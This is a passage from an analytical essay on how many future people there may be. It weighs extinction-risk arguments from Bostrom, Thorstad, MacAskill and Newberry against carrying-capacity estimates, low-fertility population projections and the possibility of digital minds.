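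Thorstad chose 20% because people who want to reduce the risk of extinction often give estimates of about that size. At a 2008 conference in Oxford, the median estimate was a 19% risk of human extinction by 2100. Ord puts the risk over the next century at one in six, though he includes disasters that ruin humanity's future without killing everyone. Newberry also cites a median of 1% by 2100 from more than 700 forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus. No one has good evidence that any of these figures would stay the same for thousands of centuries.

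### Bostrom's hundred million lives

Bostrom used his total to argue that even a tiny reduction in extinction risk is enormously valuable. If extinction would prevent at least 10¹⁶ future lives, then reducing its probability by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) saves at least 10⁸, or 100 million, lives on average.

Thorstad objects that this multiplication uses the cumulative risk, the chance that humanity dies out at any time in the billion years. A billion years is ten million centuries, so even a small risk in each century makes extinction almost certain. To have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving them all, humanity would need a constant risk of no more than about 1.8 in a million per century. (Thorstad's working paper prints 1.6, which doesn't affect the argument.) That is about a hundred-thousandth of the 20% that many of Bostrom's allies fear. People alive now might reduce the risk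 this century, and perhaps for a few centuries more, but they have little control over the risk in a million years' time.

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad shows that reducing this century's risk alone by a fixed amount f adds fB ÷ r lives, where B is the number of lives per century and r is the constant risk in each later century. With Bostrom's billion lives per century, a reduction of 10⁻⁸ saves 50 lives if r is 20% and 1,000 if r is 1%. Even removing this century's risk completely would add only one century's worth of lives, whatever the initial risk.

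Thorstad is right that Bostrom's figure of a hundred million lives requires almost no risk after the reduction. But the figure of 50 lives, which assumes a permanent 20% risk, is too low for anyone who thinks humanity has a reasonable chance of becoming safe. If people who get through this century have a 1% chance of facing no further risk for a billion years, the same reduction of 10⁻⁸ saves about a million lives. That is a hundredth of Bostrom's figure but 20,000 times the lower one.

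### A small chance of a very long future

MacAskill uses the same point to reply to high estimates of risk. A 10% chance of surviving for 500 million years gives humanity a life expectancy of at least 50 million years, even if it otherwise dies out immediately. At 10 billion lives per century, that is 5 × 10¹⁵ expected lives.

Newberry starts from the species benchmark of an expected million years. Human-made dangers could at worst reduce that to nothing, but better protection could add hundreds of millions of years. The average would fall below a million years only if the chance of lasting 500 million were less than one in 500.

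*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, adds that assuming a fixed extinction risk makes sense only for someone who is sure what that risk is. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% risk of extinction per year. That gives humanity a 90% chance of surviving a century, which sounds gloomy but plausible, and less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years, which seems far too low. Some dangers, such as asteroids, recur indefinitely, but people might face others, such as the arrival of superintelligent AI, only once.

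Suppose that someone is 90% confident that the risk is 20% per century and gives a 10% probability to a risk of one in a million. With 10 billion lives per century for up to 500 million years:

- The high risk gives 4 × 10¹⁰ lives, which contributes 3.6 × 10¹⁰ after multiplying by 90%.
- The low risk gives 9.9 × 10¹⁵ lives, which contributes 9.9 × 10¹⁴ after multiplying by 10%.

The expected total is about 10¹⁵ lives, practically all from the low-risk case. Yet this person should think humanity is slightly more likely than not to be extinct within four centuries. Averaging the two risks to get 18% before applying the formula gives only 46 billion lives, which is more than 20,000 times too small.

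Being unsure about the risk isn't enough to produce a large total, however. If every constant risk from 0% to 100% per century is treated as equally likely, humanity can expect only about 16 more centuries, even with a billion years available. Under that assumption, there is just a one-in-a-million chance that the risk is below one in a million per century. The large totals depend on very low risk being much more probable than that.

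### Whether the risk could fall so low

An extinction risk of one in a million per century is one in a hundred million per year, about a hundredth of the risk for a typical mammal species. If humanity's long-run risk fell only to the typical mammal level, the 10% in the example would contribute 10¹³ lives instead of 10¹⁵. Mass extinctions alone have come once every 30 to 100 million years, or one to three times per million centuries. To keep its risk at one in a million per century, humanity would therefore have to survive natural disasters that destroy most other species, even if it eliminated war and dangerous technology.

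There is some evidence that humanity could last until Earth becomes uninhabitable. People already search for dangerous asteroids, which no other species has done, and they have hundreds of millions of years to improve their defences. A population spread across every continent is also harder to wipe out than the small populations of early humans.

The evidence that human-made risks will fall is weaker. Sagan later described a "time of perils", in which a civilisation gains the power to destroy itself before it learns to control that power. If it survives, it becomes much safer. This would reconcile a high risk today with a very long expected future, but the chance of survival depends heavily on how long the dangerous period lasts. With a risk of 20% per century, humanity has a 33% chance of surviving five centuries, about a 1% chance of surviving 20, and about one chance in 70,000 of surviving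 50.

Thorstad considers the time of perils hypothesis poorly supported. He doubts that institutions founded now could still be reducing risk millions of years later. Even cutting the risk in every future century from 20% to 2% would leave an expected future of only 49 centuries.

*Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests that a benevolent superintelligent AI might permanently suppress other dangers, or that settling space might make humanity too widespread to destroy. The second possibility doesn't apply to estimates that assume people stay on Earth. The post gives a 5 to 10% probability that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why it wasn't 0.5% or 50%, the author replied that it was a subjective judgement. The expected total depends directly on that judgement. In the example above, lowering the probability from 10% to 0.1% lowers the expected total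 from 10¹⁵ lives to 10¹³.

### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument, which Newberry attributes to Brandon Carter, is an attempt to put an upper limit on the number of future people without estimating any risks. If everyone who will ever live were listed in order of birth, it would be surprising to find ourselves in the first 5% of the list, because only 5% of people are there. If we are past that point, and 117 billion people have been born so far, fewer than about 2.2 trillion are still to come. MacAskill's 80 trillion would put us in the first 0.15%.

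The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a version of the doomsday argument based on time in 1993. If we are living in the middle 95% of humanity's existence, its future should be between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. Gott took that past to be 200,000 years, so he was 95% confident that humanity would last another 5,100 to 7.8 million years. That range includes the million years that a typical mammal species lasts, but not the hundreds of millions of years for which Earth may stay habitable.

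Newberry replies that philosophers disagree about whether the argument is valid. On one rival view, the self-indication assumption, each of us is more likely to exist if more people ever live, which exactly cancels the argument's effect. Newberry adds that the argument is at best a starting point for someone with no other evidence, but there is evidence from fossils, natural hazards and humanity's ability to protect itself.

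If humanity never leaves Earth, the case against the doomsday argument has to rest on the other two replies, because the remaining one assumes infinite time. That reply is that the doomsday argument implies an infinite average number of people, since it leaves a small chance of extremely large totals. But Earth's time is finite, and if Bostrom's 10¹⁶ is the most people who could still be born, the same probabilities give an average of only about 1.3 trillion future people.

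## How many people would be alive at a time

The estimates that assume a steady population use figures between one billion and 11 billion. Estimates of how many people Earth could support range from under a billion to over a trillion. Demographers expect the actual population to peak at around 10 billion this century and then decline. If the decline never stopped, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born.

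### How many people Earth could support

Carrying capacity is the largest population Earth could support indefinitely. *How Many People Can the Earth Support?* (1995), by the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, surveys three centuries of estimates, which range from less than one billion to more than a trillion. In 2004 the economists Jeroen van den Bergh and Piet Rietveld combined 69 studies. Their best estimate was 7.7 billion, with lower and upper bounds of 0.65 billion and 98 billion for the technology of the time. Newberry notes that almost all published estimates are above four billion.

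Estimates vary partly because of different assumptions about diet and energy. People who eat a lot of meat need more farmland, because animals turn only a small part of their feed into food. Cheap energy makes it possible to produce fertiliser, desalinate water and grow crops indoors, and the highest estimates rely on technology that doesn't exist yet. *Earth has surpassed its sustainable human carrying capacity* (Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues, 2026) lists other factors, including the standard of living, how long the population has to last, and how much environmental damage people will accept.

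The ecological footprint expresses consumption as the number of Earths needed to renew what people use. Figures in *Reply to comment* (Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues, 2026) imply that humanity now uses about 1.7 Earths. At today's consumption per person, one Earth could therefore support about 4.8 billion people, or about 2.4 billion if people left half of its productive capacity to other species.

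Bradshaw and colleagues based their own estimate only on population records, comparing the size of the world population with its growth rate in each year since 1800. Until the end of the 1940s, the growth rate rose as the population grew. Since 1962 it has fallen as the population grew, and if that trend continued, growth would stop at 11.7 to 12.4 billion people between 2067 and 2076. They call this the maximum population, but say people could reach it only by using up fossil fuels and other stocks. Their "sustainable" figure is 2.5 billion, the population when the growth rate peaked in the earlier period.

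The 2.5 billion is the world population of about 1950, and the larger figure is the population at which a falling growth rate would reach zero, whatever made it fall, so neither number measures what Earth can produce. The biologist Phillip Haubrock objected that growth has slowed because families become smaller as societies develop. Bradshaw and colleagues replied that birth rates can fall without much economic development, as in the Indian state of Kerala, where fertility had dropped to about 1.8 births per woman by 1991. But they attribute that decline to education, public health services and the empowerment of women, which suggests that birth rates can also fall without any shortage of resources. They concede that "sustainable" carrying capacity "cannot be value-free". According to Flinders University's *Global human population pushing Earth past breaking point* (2026), the research had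 support from Population Matters, a charity that campaigns for a smaller population.

MacAskill's What We Owe The Future calculates a much higher figure. About 70 billion people would be alive at once if all the world's land outside Antarctica were as crowded as the Netherlands, which has 518 people per square kilometre, about nine times the average for that land. The microscopist Antoni van Leeuwenhoek made the same comparison in 1679, when Holland was less crowded, and got 13.4 billion.

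MacAskill points out that the Netherlands is a net exporter of farm products, so its density needn't mean it depends on food from elsewhere. But the country is flat, fertile and well watered, while the land in his calculation includes the Sahara and Siberia. Dutch farms also import animal feed, which the world as a whole can't do. The Dutch example is therefore better evidence that people can live comfortably at that density than that Earth could feed 70 billion people.

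With lives of 100 years, a million years at each of these populations would give:

| Standing population | Basis | Future lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Bostrom's assumption | 10¹³ |
| 2.5 billion | Bradshaw and colleagues, "sustainable" | 2.5 × 10¹³ |
| 7.7 billion | Van den Bergh and Rietveld's best estimate | 7.7 × 10¹³ |
| 12 billion | Bradshaw and colleagues, maximum | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 70 billion | Density of the Netherlands | 7 × 10¹⁴ |
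| 1 trillion | Among the highest estimates | 10¹⁶ |

Bostrom's figure of one billion is a cautious estimate of how many people Earth can support. Bradshaw and colleagues estimate that 985 million people were alive in 1800, when there was no synthetic fertiliser and most of the world burned little coal. However, one billion is not a cautious forecast of the future population, since standard demographic models, as Thorstad notes, give a significant chance of a population well below that.

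### What demographers project

The UN (2024) expects the world's population to grow from 8.2 billion to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. *World Population Prospects 2024* gives an 80% probability that the population will peak this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier. These were still the UN's latest projections in October 2026.

Newer work suggests an earlier and lower peak. In August 2026 the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick projected that the population would peak at 9 billion in 2056. They found fertility still trending downwards in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of a lasting halt in any of them, according to the Chinese news outlet 红星新闻's report *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026).

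A few projections continue to 2300. In one by IIASA demographer Samir KC, the population falls to about 4.2 billion by 2300 if fertility settles at 1.75 births per woman, and KC's other scenarios range from about one billion to more than 15 billion (IIASA, *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?*, 2026). KC stresses that even the low figures "are not extinction scenarios" (*Humanity after the peak*, 2026). An earlier projection has a median of 7.5 billion in 2300 and a likely range of 2 to 26 billion (Nater, *Between 2 and 26 billion?*, 2023). An older UN projection has about 9 billion people that year if fertility stabilises at around two births per woman (The Dialogue, *World Population to 2300*).

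### Why low birth rates lead to such a small total

*With a Whimper*, by the economists Geruso and Spears (2023), estimates how many people would ever be born if low fertility continued indefinitely. Its model follows the UN projection until 2100, then moves every country to the same fertility rate over a few decades. If that rate were 1.66 births per woman, the US rate in 2020, fewer than 30 billion more people would be born. Since about 120 billion have already been born, humanity would be "four-fifths over". The paper uses 1.66 as an example and doesn't predict it.

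A rough version of the sum needs only the present number of births and replacement fertility, the number of births per woman that keeps a population constant in the long run. About 105 boys are born for every 100 girls, so 100 women need 205 children to have 100 daughters, plus one or two more because some children die young. That makes replacement fertility about 2.07 in a population with low mortality. There are about 140 million births a year, and a generation lasts about 28 years:

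140 million × 28 = 3.9 billion births per generation

1.66 ÷ 2.07 = 0.80, so each generation is 0.80 times the size of the last

3.9 billion × (1 + 0.80 + 0.80² + …) = 3.9 billion ÷ (1 − 0.80) = about 20 billion

At 1.8 births per woman, each generation is 0.87 times the size of the last and the total is about 30 billion. Geruso and Spears get somewhat higher totals because fertility in their model stays higher until 2100. The table converts their results from shares of all human lives to numbers, using 120 billion past births.

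| Births per woman in the long run | Future lives, rough sum | Future lives, Geruso and Spears | Year when births fall below 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 30 billion | 36 billion | 2660 |
| 1.66 | 20 billion | 26 billion | 2445 |
| 1.5 | 14 billion | 21 billion | 2345 |
| 1.2 | 9 billion | 20 billion | 2280 |
| 1.0 | 8 billion | 20 billion | 2270 |

In the rough sum for 1.66, almost 90% of the births happen within 280 years. The last few people would die nearly 3,000 years from now, but Geruso and Spears think there is "something silly" about following the projection that far. They worry more that a few million or a few hundred million people might not survive a disaster that a larger population could.

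The total grows very quickly as fertility approaches replacement. At 2.0 births per woman, the rough sum gives about 115 billion. Reaching MacAskill's 80 trillion would require fertility within about 0.0001 of replacement. At 2.08, slightly above replacement, the population would double every 4,000 years and reach 8 trillion after 40,000. No fixed birth rate could realistically keep the population steady for a million years. Birth rates would have to rise when the population got small, and either fall or be offset by more deaths when it got large.

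### How Thorstad uses the projections

Thorstad argues that Bostrom and MacAskill ask how many people Earth could hold, when they should ask how many it is likely to hold. For most of history the two numbers were closely linked, because people had more children whenever there was more food. Industrial societies could feed far more people than they do, yet world fertility has fallen from over five births per woman in 1965 to about 2.3. Thorstad concludes that the five million figures in MacAskill's full diagram, each standing for 10 billion people, might shrink to two or three.

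This greatly reduces the value of preventing extinction. If 30 billion future lives are at stake, reducing extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point would save 300 lives on average, compared with the 100 million Bostrom calculated.

It also changes Sagan's comparison between extinction and a smaller nuclear war. If a war killed a tenth of humanity and the survivors kept the same low birth rate, every later generation would also be a tenth smaller. Extinction would then eliminate about ten times as many present and future lives as the war, instead of a million times as many. Sagan objected to the ten-to-one ratio. Thorstad cites Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, who similarly conclude that wars and famines matter perhaps a tenth or a hundredth as much as extinction.

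Thorstad accepts that the projections could be wrong, but says that even people who doubt them need not expect the population to stay near carrying capacity.

### Whether birth rates could recover

The decline could stop if groups with many children became a larger share of the population. Geruso and Spears reply that fertility is falling in these groups too. They divided India's population into 16 groups by education, region and religion, and found a decline in every one. A high fertility rate used to be six children per woman and is now about 2.5. Children also leave the groups they grow up in. In populations with fewer than three births per woman, differences between families raise the next generation's fertility by only about 4% on average, for example from 1.66 to 1.73 births per woman. A simulation they cite suggests that a small group with very high fertility would need about seven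 centuries to have a major effect on world population.

These replies are convincing for the next few centuries, but seven centuries is very short compared with a million years. A group of one million people that grew by 10% per generation, after subtracting everyone who left, would reach a billion in about 2,000 years. Geruso and Spears doubt that a group could stay so distinct once it had hundreds of millions of members. This doubt is reasonable for any particular group, but a single group that stayed distinct and kept growing would eventually be enough to make the whole population grow.

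Thorstad argues that technology has already made raising children easier, yet birth rates fell. Washing machines, disposable nappies and fertility treatment spread during the decline, and working hours nearly halved in many countries. Geruso and Spears don't rule out artificial wombs and robot nannies, which would save parents far more work than a washing machine does, but they warn that a shrinking population would have fewer scientists and engineers to invent them.

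Governments have had little success in raising birth rates. Geruso and Spears looked at 27 countries with good records where the average number of children over a woman's lifetime had fallen below 1.9 for women born since 1950. The average has not risen back above two in any of them, although some of their governments try to support parents. Japan's yearly fertility rate has been below replacement for about 50 years. This is good evidence against a quick recovery but weaker evidence about the distant future, because the 27 countries have gone through many of the same social changes and the records cover only a few decades of births.

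Some population forecasts have been accurate over about three decades. The UN's 1968 projection for 2000 was off by less than 5%, and its 1990 projection for 2025 was slightly closer. This accuracy is possible because most of the next generation's parents are already alive. That advantage lasts only a generation or two, and a million years contains about 36,000 generations.

Spears and Geruso developed their argument in a book, *After the Spike* (2025). In an interview with Life & Letters (2025), a University of Texas magazine, they argued that humanity's problem will be too few people, but they didn't call for particular policies or very large families. Karpf, in *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, accuses them of dismissing the possibility that later generations will want different things. Spears and Geruso do allow for a reversal, and cite a forecast that puts its chance at 10% by 2300.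 They claim that no known force will automatically bring fertility back to two children per woman.

### If the population levels off

In *depopulation and longtermism*, a summary of the published version of *With a Whimper*, Geruso leaves open whether the population will eventually stabilise or continue to fall. The number of future lives depends almost entirely on which happens. If the population levels off at one billion for a million years, there will be 10 trillion future lives, nearly 400 times the 26 billion in Geruso and Spears's main example. At that level, 26 billion lives would take 2,600 years. A population of 100 million over the same million years would give a trillion lives.

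Even a small chance that the population levels off therefore accounts for most of the expected total. A 1% chance of a population of one billion lasting a million years adds 100 billion expected lives, about four times as many as the decline would allow. Someone using the projections would expect as few lives as Thorstad suggests only if they thought the chance of levelling off was well below 1%, or if they expected humanity to die out early for other reasons.

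Geruso and Spears argue that a small population would be more vulnerable, partly because it would have fewer specialists and produce fewer inventions. However, humanity has survived with small populations before, though at a time when nuclear weapons did not exist. Bradshaw and colleagues estimate that about 323 million people were alive in the year 1000, and there were far fewer through most of prehistory.

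### Counting digital people

Newberry also considers people whose minds run on computers, which could make the total on Earth much larger without any change in human birth rates. He estimates that Earth could support about 140 trillion of them at a time, by dividing 1% of the sunlight reaching Earth by the power a human brain uses. Over a million years, that would be roughly 10¹⁸ lives.

His text and his footnote give different inputs. The text has 1,730 terawatts of sunlight and 20 watts per brain, which would support only about 865 billion digital people. The footnote has 170,000 terawatts and divides by 12, which gives the 140 trillion:

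1% × 170,000 terawatts ÷ 12 watts = 140 trillion

The footnote's figure for sunlight is close to the total reaching the top of the atmosphere. The smaller figure is about 1% of that, so the text may apply the 1% factor twice. The text's inputs would give about 9 × 10¹⁵ lives over a million years, less than a hundredth of Newberry's total.

Newberry calls the 1% conservative, but it amounts to 1,700 terawatts, more than 80 times humanity's present energy use. To supply that much power, 20% efficient solar panels would have to cover an area equal to about a third of the world's land. However, digital minds might eventually need less power than brains.

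The low birth rates that Thorstad emphasises might not limit the number of digital people. He points out that someone could program them to value expansion, which would make them far more likely than humans to approach the number that Earth could support. But Newberry acknowledges that a computer could be very intelligent without being a person in the moral sense.
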